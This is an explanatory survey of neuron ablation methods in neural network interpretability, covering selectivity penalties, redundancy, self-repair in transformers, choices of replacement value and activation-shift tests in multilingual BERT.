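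Zhou and colleagues regard their findings as compatible with the earlier ones, and the numbers support that view. But the findings change the practical advice, since an engineer who pruned the bed unit because overall accuracy hardly moved would have a smaller network that often fails to recognize bedrooms.

### Changing selectivity during training

Neither of these ablation experiments shows whether a network has to develop selective units, because the rest of the network learned its weights while the removed unit was still present. If several units encode the same property, removing one may also do little damage even though the network needs that property.

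Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{selectivity}}$$

The bar means the average over each layer's units and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

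In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With $\alpha$ at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary network's. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network could lose 60% of its selectivity with no loss of accuracy, and when it lost about 95%, accuracy fell by around 2 points.

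Training could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to directions across many units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, though it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore seems to have removed selectivity from most of the network rather than moving it.

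These results show that a network can learn to classify images with far less selectivity than it would normally develop. But training with the penalty produces a different network, so an ordinary network may still use its selective units. The accuracy figures also combine all classes, so they don't contradict the finding about bedrooms and waterfalls.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training to find out why networks develop so much selectivity if they can do without it. In 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet, average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell again within a few epochs in the early and middle layers. Removing the most selective units from these layers generally did more damage during the first epochs than later.

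They then applied a strong penalty, with $\alpha$ at −20, to the early and middle layers only. Networks penalized from the start did significantly worse throughout training. Networks penalized from the fifth epoch onwards did almost as well as ordinary ones, and starting the penalty after just one epoch was also nearly harmless. With $\alpha$ at −1, even a penalty from the start made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that networks tolerate a mild reduction.

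Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from a phase of training in which they were useful. This would give networks a second source of information they no longer use, besides word embeddings. The paper leaves open how selectivity helps in the first epoch. Some of the harm from penalizing selectivity may come from disruption, since strong penalties and strong rewards for it both skewed the networks' early predictions towards certain classes.

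Even during the first epochs, removing units in random order from the early and middle layers did more damage than removing the most selective ones first. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective units first did more damage throughout training. Selective units therefore matter more to overall accuracy near the output than in earlier layers.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) draw on this debate in their position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, to argue that a hypothesis about removing neurons should predict what the damage will affect. They rate the hypothesis that removing feature-selective neurons will lower test accuracy as only average. A stronger one would predict, for example, that removing neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also propose removing directions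 that represent curves across many neurons, to see whether that does more damage.

### Grammatical properties in language models

Leavitt and Morcos, as well as Ranadive and colleagues, cite Dalvi and colleagues for the finding that removing units selective for linguistic features harms language networks more than removing less selective ones. The evidence is weaker than these citations suggest, because Dalvi and colleagues compared the top and bottom neurons in their probe rankings only in the probe, not in the running translator.

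A property-specific test of a language model needs sentences in which the property decides the answer. In "The author of the letters writes", the verb has to agree with "author" even though "letters" is closer. A researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives "writes" and "write" before and after ablating a neuron. Ablating a neuron that carries grammatical number may have a large effect on this choice but a negligible effect on perplexity.

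Lakretz and colleagues (2019) used a test of this kind in *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*. They removed units one at a time, scored verb agreement, and found two units that carry number over long distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural. They also used a probe to decode number from the activations, and found further units that hold number only over short distances. All of these are "number units", but ablation showed that the model relies on the long-distance units for agreement, while decoding shows only that the short-distance units encode number.

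*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* applies the same idea to large groups of units and many grammatical rules. Its models are 12-layer versions of GPT-2, each trained on English and one of 15 other languages. The test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in 67 grammatical categories. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is not, as with "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50% on average.

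To choose the units, the study follows a statistical procedure from AlKhamissi and colleagues, modelled on the way neuroscientists locate language areas in the brain. For each grammatical category, it compares the size of a unit's activation at the end of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, using Welch's t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_a - \bar{x}_u}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n_a + s_u^2/n_u}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average size of the activation, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of sentences, for the acceptable ($a$) and unacceptable ($u$) sentences. The 5% of units with the highest $t$ in each attention and feed-forward component count as syntactic, a total of 3,223 units per model. Like PROBELESS, the score compares averages, but it also accounts for the spread of the activations. Choosing the highest $t$ leaves out units that respond more strongly to unacceptable sentences, although the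 model could use those just as well to tell the two apart.

Removing these units lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. The attention units mattered slightly more than the feed-forward ones. This gap widened when the researchers put a translation of the acceptable sentence, in the model's other language, before each English sentence.

The effect is small. English-only models trained in the same way scored about 77%, so losing all ability to tell the sentences apart would lower accuracy by about 27 points, to the 50% expected by chance. The models evidently keep most of this ability without the selected units. The study also used BLiMP both to select the units and to measure the damage, so some of the selected units may respond to peculiarities of the BLiMP sentences, an advantage the random units did not have.

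The averages cover all 67 categories, so they don't show whether removing the units for one rule leaves performance on the other rules intact. The researchers scored the ablated models on grammatical judgements rather than on predicting ordinary text, so the result supports the claim that these units contribute to such judgements, but not that the models need them for their main task.

### Two cells on one Sudoku board

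Testing whether neurons serve one specific property requires a second property that ablating them should not affect. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, had such a control in every example. They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one move at a time, where each move names a cell and a digit. The model solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles.

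Their neurons are units inside the last feed-forward layer. For each neuron and cell, they took the neuron's average activation when only one digit was still possible in that cell and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. The difference was close to zero for nearly all pairs, but 91 neurons had a difference above 3. Of the board's 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and 10 had two.

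Kniazev and Fijalkow then took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. On each board, they took the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill, replaced each neuron's activation with its average, and measured the effect on both cells.

| Move | Change in the move's score (logit) | Change in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct digit in the targeted cell | −11.4 | −0.59 |
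| Correct digit in the other cell | +0.66 | Not reported |

A logit is the score a model gives an option before it converts the scores into probabilities. A fall of 11.4 divides an option's odds relative to an unaffected option by about 90,000, so a change of 0.66 is tiny by comparison. Kniazev and Fijalkow add that the intact model splits its probability roughly evenly between the two moves. That can't be quite right, because a probability that falls by 0.59 on average must have averaged at least 0.59 beforehand.

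Each neuron is highly specific to its cell, but it doesn't determine which digit goes there. The correct digit already ranks first among the nine options for its cell in 98.77% of cases before the last feed-forward layer. The neuron then raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount and hardly affects other cells, so in effect it determines whether the model fills that cell now.

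A different measure could therefore make the same ablation look harmless. The model's preferred digit within the cell would probably stay the same, since all nine scores fall together. The share of correct next moves might hardly change either, because the model can fill the other cell first, which is also correct. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured the two moves rather than the share of puzzles the altered model solves, so the neurons' importance for the whole task remains unknown.

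The experiment also shows that activations can be used to find neurons that matter. The researchers selected these neurons only by when they were active, and the ablation confirmed that the model uses them. However, the conditions were favourable, because the neurons are in the last layer, where selective units also mattered most in the image networks, and the model has a separate output for every combination of cell and digit. A language model has no separate outputs for tense and number, which are only part of what distinguishes one word from another.

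### Matching the score to the claim

The word "important" covers at least four different claims in these studies, and each needs its own score and comparison.

| Claim about a set of neurons | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs them for its main task | Loss, accuracy or BLEU over ordinary inputs | Removing equally many random neurons |
| The model needs them for a property | Accuracy where the property decides the answer | Removing equally many random neurons |
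| They serve that property in particular | The same, plus accuracy where the property doesn't matter | Removing neurons chosen for another property |
| A network must develop such neurons to learn the task | Accuracy after training that suppresses them | Ordinary training |

A result for one row doesn't establish the claim in another. The bed unit fails the first test but passes the second. For the syntactic units in the bilingual models, there is some evidence for the second claim but none yet for the third. The best evidence for the third claim comes from the Sudoku neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested the fourth claim and found that networks can work with less selectivity, but this doesn't show whether the first three claims hold for any particular network.

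Applying the second row to a property such as tense requires some care, because plain accuracy on past-tense verbs doesn't distinguish the wrong tense from the wrong verb. If the correct word is "walked", an ablated model that writes "walks" has the tense wrong, while one that writes "jumped" has the right tense but the wrong verb. A large loss of accuracy on these words could therefore mean that the neurons carry the identity of verbs rather than their tense. A stricter score would count only errors where the model keeps the right verb but changes its tense.

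## What removing neurons can and cannot show

Removing neurons from the model can mislead even when the researcher measures the right score. The network may use a neuron's information but perform just as well without it, because other neurons hold copies or later layers compensate. Removing a neuron that carries almost no information can also do great damage, because its activation is replaced with a value that later layers never received in training.

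### Copies of the same information

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small example in which removing a neuron does not remove the information it carries, because another neuron holds a copy. A network stores a label $y$, either +1 or −1, in two neurons, so its vector is $h = (y, y)$. A trained probe happens to read the first neuron. Setting that neuron to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the altered vectors reads $y$ perfectly from the second neuron. Performance on the main task collapses if the network's later layers read only the first neuron, and is unchanged if they read only the second. Since the label is still in the vector, neither result shows whether the network could do the task without the label.

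The later layers may also use both neurons. Suppose the main task is to output $y$, the network computes $o = h_1 + h_2$ and answers with the sign of $o$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yo})$, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

| Neurons set to zero | Output when $y = +1$ | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Either one | 1 | 100% | 0.31 |
| Both | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

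Someone who removes one neuron at a time and counts correct answers will conclude that neither matters. Removing both reduces the network to guessing. The interaction between two neurons is the damage $\Delta$ from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone:

$$I(1,2) = \Delta(\{1,2\}) - \Delta(\{1\}) - \Delta(\{2\})$$

For accuracy, this is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 points. Single ablations can't reveal it, however many neurons the researcher tests.

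Jiang looked for surviving copies in trained networks. Most were small, with four layers of 128 neurons each, and they covered five designs, including transformers and LSTMs. Each network had to keep track of a state while reading a sequence. Depending on the task, the state was whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (parity), how deeply the current bracket was nested, or the result of a series of permutations. Jiang trained a linear probe to predict the state from one layer's activations, removed the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what remained.

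The new probes did as well as the old ones. In a transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. In a Mamba network (a recent recurrent design) trained on parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Removing one direction changed the probe's accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two of the 60 combinations of task, design and random starting point.

On parity and permutations, removing that one direction cost the networks at most 4.9% of their accuracy, which would normally suggest that they hardly used it. Jiang then went on removing directions by iterative nullspace projection, the method behind amnesic probing, for up to 100 rounds, and measured the relative loss:

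$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A value of 1 means the network can only guess. In nine of the ten combinations of design and task, the loss was now between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing equally many random directions produced a loss of at most 0.039. Jiang fine-tuned two larger pretrained models on parity. Removing up to 256 directions from them produced losses of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with under 0.03 for random directions. Even these removals were incomplete, since the probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models.

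*Refit the Probe* is a single-author preprint about small sequence models, and it removes directions rather than neurons. Its probes predict the same answer the network has to give. A network that solves parity must represent parity somewhere, so it's not very surprising that it depends on that information, but a translation model need not depend on part of speech. More generally, a small drop in performance after one removal is poor evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

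In one of Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions from the last layer of a Mamba network trained on parity reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network still solved the task. This is strange because only a normalisation step and the output layer come after that layer. Perhaps the information survived in a form that linear probes miss.

The same problem affects the 2018 translation experiment. A probe retrained on the 200 lowest-ranked neurons still labelled four in five words correctly, so removing the few dozen neurons ranked highest for part of speech must have left most of the part-of-speech information in place. The drop in BLEU measured the effect of losing those particular neurons, so it can't show how well the model would translate without any information about part of speech.

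### How redundant the neurons are

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, estimated how redundant the neurons in BERT and XLNet are. They grouped each model's 9,984 neurons by how strongly their activations correlated, kept one random neuron from each group, and trained classifiers for eleven tasks on those neurons. They could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering average accuracy.

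Most of the discarded neurons were probably not strict copies. The grouping used the distance $1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, with a threshold of 0.7. Neurons could therefore share a group even if their correlations averaged only about 0.3. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, around 95% of the groups lay within one layer or two adjacent ones. This is partly expected, because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives and passes on the sum.

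These figures also come from classifiers trained on recorded activations. They show that a classifier needs few of the neurons, but not that BERT could run without the others. Tests on running models suggest that at least some neurons can be removed, since Antverg and Belinkov zeroed hundreds in a layer of multilingual BERT without raising its error rate.

### Later layers that compensate

In the examples so far, removing neurons does not change what the rest of the network does. In a transformer, removing neurons changes the input to later layers, so their contributions may change too.

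McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using factual-recall prompts. For each layer, they calculated a direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-ranked next word. They also calculated a total effect, which is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation may also spoil later computations.

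When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the preferred word's score by more than before. (Attention layers carry information from one word to another.) Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it by less. If the ablated layer had contributed 4 points, but one later layer added 2 more than usual and another subtracted 1 less, the score would fall by only 1 point. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It surprised them because the developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

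Researchers now call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in the later layers of several models, on general text as well as factual prompts. The repair was incomplete and noisy, and it varied a lot between attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. The study traced part of it to a sparse set of feed-forward units that erase what earlier layers have written.

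A much-studied case in the small version of GPT-2 shows how large the resulting error can be. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in producing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads identified in earlier work did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of what each did alone.

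To find such backups, they compare the effect of removing a head $u$ in two conditions:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

Here $S$ is the set of main heads and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the model's output changes when $u$ is removed. Removing a backup that is idle in the intact model has almost no effect, but removing it after $S$ is gone has a large one. Removing a useless head has almost no effect in either condition. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew once $S$ was gone put a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. When the researchers replaced the three main heads in $S$ with other sets of three whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance, so the growth depends on which heads are missing.

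Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely idle backup can be indistinguishable from a useless part of the network on every measure taken one part at a time in the intact model. The proof covers a part's activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of removing the part alone. A probe ranking is based on activations, so researchers can't rely on it to tell the two apart. Gong and colleagues' own method requires the researcher to already know the main set, and they tested it on attention heads, not neurons.

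Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on when a component fails. On their account, some later units oppose an earlier signal all the time, and ablating the signal merely releases the opposition. They tested this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two feed-forward units accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the activation of these core units in steps between its value for a true statement and its value for the matching false one, and measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the right verdict:

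$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its normal activation, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements and −1 when the core has the value from the opposite statement. For example, if own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, the unit contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 after a full swap. Someone who saw only the values for the intact model and the full swap would think that the unit had compensated for the change to the core.

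Of the 81 later units and directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two held-out doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This suggests a gradual response rather than a switch, at least for this task and these units. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the units because their output favours or suppresses words such as "true" and "false". They also report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name task follow the same rule.

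Whichever account is right, ablation can correctly measure how much removing a component harms the model's output and still understate what the component contributes while it is in place. A near-zero loss means that the model can work about as well without the component, but the component may still have been contributing before it was removed.

### Damage from the replacement value

The opposite error needs no backups at all. Take a neuron $h$ that averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let its small fluctuations have nothing to do with the main task. The task is again to predict $m$, which is +1 or −1. The network's output is

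$$o = 2m + h - 5$$

and the network answers with the sign of $o$. During training, it learned to subtract 5 because $h$ is always close to 5.

| Value given to $h$ | Output when $m = +1$ | Output when $m = -1$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | About 2 | About −2 | 100% |
| Zero | −3 | −7 | 50% |
| Its mean | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| Its value on another input | About 2 | About −2 | 100% |

Zeroing the neuron moves its activation by 50 standard deviations, and the network then gives the same answer for every input. Replacing the activation with its mean barely changes it and does no harm. The neuron carries no information about $m$, but the rest of the network relies on its activation being near 5.

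Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in Meta's LLaMA2 models are thousands of times larger than typical ones. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they occur in two neurons out of 4,096, and only at the first word of the text and the first full stop or line break. The larger of the two averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation is about 0.2 in size. Sun and colleagues replaced these activations once, in the layer where they first appear.

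| Replacement | 7B: perplexity | 7B: accuracy | 13B: perplexity | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on a set of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy is averaged over five question-answering tests. Zeroing at most four activations destroys the smaller model's performance, while fixing them at their means has almost no effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that these activations work as learned constants. The model depends on them, but someone who only tried zeroing them could easily think that they carry vital information about the text.

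The same thing happens with activations of ordinary size. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 feed-forward units in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that mattered for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin, the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had no effect on it. The effect recurred with rephrased questions, and zeroing the same units cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions, which makes this a solid result by the usual standards.

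Yavuz then replaced the units' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. Replacing them with their means did no damage either. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 but typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The units evidently supply something close to a constant, and there is no sign that they hold the answer to any particular question. They could still carry information that all the questions share, such as the multiple-choice format, because swapping values between capital questions can't remove it.

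Each replacement value thus removes something different, and each has its own weakness.

| Replacement | What it removes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The neuron's average and its variation | Zero may lie far outside the normal range |
| Mean | Only the variation | The mean may itself be unusual: a neuron that is always 0 or 10 is never 5 |
| Value from another input | The link between the neuron and this input | It may insert misleading information, and results vary from draw to draw |

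McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. They wanted the average effect, and individual prompts gave such different results that a single draw would have been unreliable.

Ahmad and colleagues express all three choices on their dose scale. If $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on two matched inputs and $\Delta$ is the difference between them, setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

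$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.9 on a true statement and 5.1 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to the pair's mean, 5, gives a dose of 0, which removes only the distinction between the two. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 50 on the true statement and −50 on the false one, although natural activations lie between −1 and 1 on this scale. The dose from zeroing depends on how close the pair's activations are, so it differs from pair to pair and the researcher does not choose it. Ahmad and colleagues claim that their straight-line rule holds only between −1 and 1, because the response levels off beyond a full swap.

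The 2018 translation experiments also set neurons to zero. The error is less likely there, because an LSTM neuron's activation always lies between −1 and 1 and the activations of the top-ranked position neurons vary widely over a sentence. Only repeating the experiments with each neuron set to its mean activation could rule the error out.

### One at a time or all together

Removing neurons together can expose redundancy that removing them one at a time misses. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study of image classifiers by Amjad and colleagues, which confirmed that removing single selective units does little harm. But when Amjad and colleagues removed such units cumulatively, the results suggested that selectivity is useful.

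Removing a group of units together doesn't show how many of them were needed for the effect. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* that takes two steps to solve. The model answered "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 feed-forward units, it answered "Simba", the main character. Yavuz reproduced this kind of effect in three smaller models with groups of 12 units, few enough to test all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets.

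Yavuz copied the units' activations from the run on a simpler question into the run on a harder one, rather than removing the units. In one pair, the harder question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the simpler one asks who the main character is. An answer counted as flipped if the copying made the model rank the intermediate name ("Simba") above the right answer. Copying the activations of 12 random units never flipped an answer.

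| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 units | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Questions where two separate subsets each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 units | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 units | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 units | 7 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In more than half of the flipped cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer. So when it is true that "these 12 units change the answer", the same is also true of several smaller groups. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was above. That makes sense, since a smaller effect is enough to change an answer when the margin is small. But Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

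The units mostly acted independently. On average, a subset's effect was about 80% of the sum of its members' individual effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold. This looks like the opposite of the GPT-2 name task, where the joint damage was nearly twice the sum. Yavuz's choice of units may explain much of the difference. All 12 had strong individual effects, measured or estimated, so the selection excluded any backup unit that does nothing until something else fails.

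Yavuz found that copying activations from an unrelated question also lowered the margin, by 85% to 92%. So part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than inserting the wrong one. The study is small, with one author and at most 11 questions per model.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports very little damage from removing a group of features. The task was again to name the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 small and found, for each of 16 names, at least one feature that was far more active when that name was the right answer. Removing one of these features lowered the margin by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing the top 15 together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still got 98.4% of the prompts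 right.

Munigety infers that the network has redundant pathways for the task. That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because the ten most selective features each correspond to a different name. For a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the features for Tom and Carol would matter little even in a network with no redundancy. Removing 15 features therefore removes only one or two relevant ones per prompt, which fits the small average loss. A stronger test would remove many features that all support the same name.

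The same study compared a feature's selectivity with the damage from removing it and found a correlation of −0.56, so more selective features tended to matter less. With only ten features, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Rewording the prompts gave a clearer result. The features still responded almost as strongly, but the average damage from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An ablation result may therefore hold only for the kind of sentence the researcher tested.

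### Controls that make a result readable

Removing random neurons is the most common control, but its result depends on how many are removed. In Jiang's bracket task, the erasure covered 100 of the layer's 128 directions, and removing 100 random ones reduced the accuracy above chance by 31% to 64%. With 32 directions, the contrast was much clearer for the transformer and the two Mamba designs. Removing random directions reduced their accuracy above chance by under 4%, while removing the probe's directions reduced it by 56% to 83%.

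The random set should also match the chosen one in how much the intervention changes the activations. Sun and colleagues compared the massive activations with equally many of median size, and zeroing the median ones did no harm. But zeroing a typical activation changes it by about 0.2 rather than 2,500, so this comparison can't separate an activation's role from its size. The test with means separates them better. Jiang used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing one of these reduced accuracy by at most 0.4% in relative terms in any of 32 cases, so the amount of variance removed doesn't explain the cases where removing the probe's direction did more damage.

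A mismatch can also make the chosen direction look harmless. Many researchers rescale activations to the same spread before training a probe, as Sajjad and colleagues recommend. To remove the probe's direction from the network, they then have to convert its weights back to the original scale:

$$w_j = \frac{w_j^{\text{rescaled}}}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is neuron $j$'s standard deviation. If two neurons both have a rescaled weight of 1, and their standard deviations are 2 and 0.02, the converted weights are 0.5 and 50. The direction now points almost entirely along the neuron that barely varies, and removing it changes the vectors very little. In the pretrained Mamba model, the probe's direction for parity carried no more variance than a random one. Removing it cost 0.02%, a figure that Jiang rightly treats as uninformative. A ranking has a similar problem, because a neuron that hardly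 varies can rank high after rescaling, and replacing it with its mean will then do next to nothing.

Training a new probe after the ablation takes little compute and helps check whether the information is gone. If the new probe succeeds, the ablation has tested only how much the network depends on those particular neurons or directions, not whether it needs the label. If the new probe fails, the information may still be present in a nonlinear form.

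The score used to measure an ablation's effect needs to be able to rise and fall. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on two tasks. The model got 0.0% of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on repeating a sequence of words, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answer. The logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer averaged −7.44 on the additions and −0.83 on the repetition task, and it can fall further on both.

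Researchers should also choose components on one set of examples and test them on another. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five attention heads whose removal hurt copying most. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, so its probability fell by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, and a comparison with other heads from the same layers gave the same result. Yavuz drew only one random set per question.

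Huang then asked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for addition. They seemed to, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference, and in a larger rerun that share rose to 27%. The heads matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter more for copying than for addition.

A more basic check is whether the code removes the intended component. Each of the 12 attention heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes the heads together. Removing the first head requires zeroing the first 64 numbers before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed the first 64 numbers afterwards, which removes a little of every head's contribution. The head scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important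 heads shared no heads. The faulty version runs without errors and produces a plausible ranking.

A similar mistake can happen with neurons in the hidden representation, because software libraries don't all return the same vector for "the output of a layer". A block of the Mamba model returns its own result and the running sum separately, and the sum doesn't yet include the result. Jiang found that a probe trained on that sum alone uses a vector that differs from the true one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. If the ablation then acts on the true vector, the probe and the ablation concern different quantities. To guard against such errors, Huang's code runs tests before each experiment. They check that the intervention sets the chosen entries to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and that the model's original output returns once the intervention is switched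 off.

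## Testing rankings by shifting activations instead of removing them

Setting a neuron to zero or to its average removes information. A researcher can also insert different information by shifting the activation towards its usual value for another label, then checking whether the output changes to match. Antverg and Belinkov used both methods in multilingual BERT to compare three neuron rankings: LINEAR (by a probe's weights), GAUSSIAN (by a probe's performance) and PROBELESS (by differences between averages). They did so because studies of individual neurons had measured encoded information without checking whether the model uses it, which they call the second pitfall of neuron rankings.

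### Zeroing neurons in multilingual BERT

They altered the chosen neurons in layer 2, 7 or 12 at every word that has the attribute being studied, such as tense. The remaining layers then ran on the altered vectors and predicted a word at each position. They did not mask any words, so the intact model mostly reproduced its input. The error rate is the share of words the model failed to reproduce.

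In the earlier transformer results, zeroing had very little effect, and no ranking clearly did better than the others. The model could usually lose 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons before the error rate rose. The errors seldom concerned the attribute. The model tended to produce common words such as "and" or "if", and once 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, it produced mostly meaningless punctuation.

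Redundancy probably accounts for some of this, but setting neurons to zero is also an odd way to change a word's tense. If a neuron averages 0.8 on present-tense verbs and −0.4 on past-tense verbs, zero lies between the two. Setting the neuron to zero therefore weakens the evidence for the present without supplying much for the past, and hundreds of untouched neurons still indicate the present.

### Moving a neuron towards another label

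The alternative is an activation shift, which Antverg and Belinkov call translation, in the geometric sense. To turn a word with label $l$ into one with label $l'$, they change each of the top $k$ neurons in a ranking to

$$h'_j = h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(l') - q_j(l)\big)$$

and leave the other neurons alone. Here $h_j$ is neuron $j$'s activation and $q_j(l)$ its average over all training words with label $l$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ depends on the neuron's rank. It is 8 for the top neuron and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. Earlier work by Gonen and colleagues had used the same kind of shift to change a word's language, but with one coefficient for all neurons.

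Suppose the example neuron has an activation of 0.9 at "makes". The difference between its averages is −1.2, so a coefficient of 1 would move it to −0.3, close to its usual value for past-tense verbs. A coefficient of 8 would move it to −8.7, far beyond anything typical of either tense. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum coefficients from 1 to 12 on separate data. Low values produced few of the wanted changes, while high values produced more but also widened the gap between wanted changes and total errors. They chose 8 as a compromise.

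A change counts as a success if the model keeps the lemma (the dictionary form) but gives the attribute a different value. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts. "Make" doesn't, because it is still in the present tense, and neither does "prepared", which is a different verb. The correct-lemma, wrong-value score is the share of all predictions that change in this way. Software had to identify the lemma and label of each predicted word, which limited the experiment to English, Spanish and French.

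This score distinguishes a change of tense from a change of verb, which plain accuracy can't do, but it is still somewhat lenient. A Spanish adjective that changes from masculine singular to feminine plural counts as a success for gender, even though its number has changed too. If an attribute has more than two values, a change to any value other than the original counts, not just a change to the intended one.

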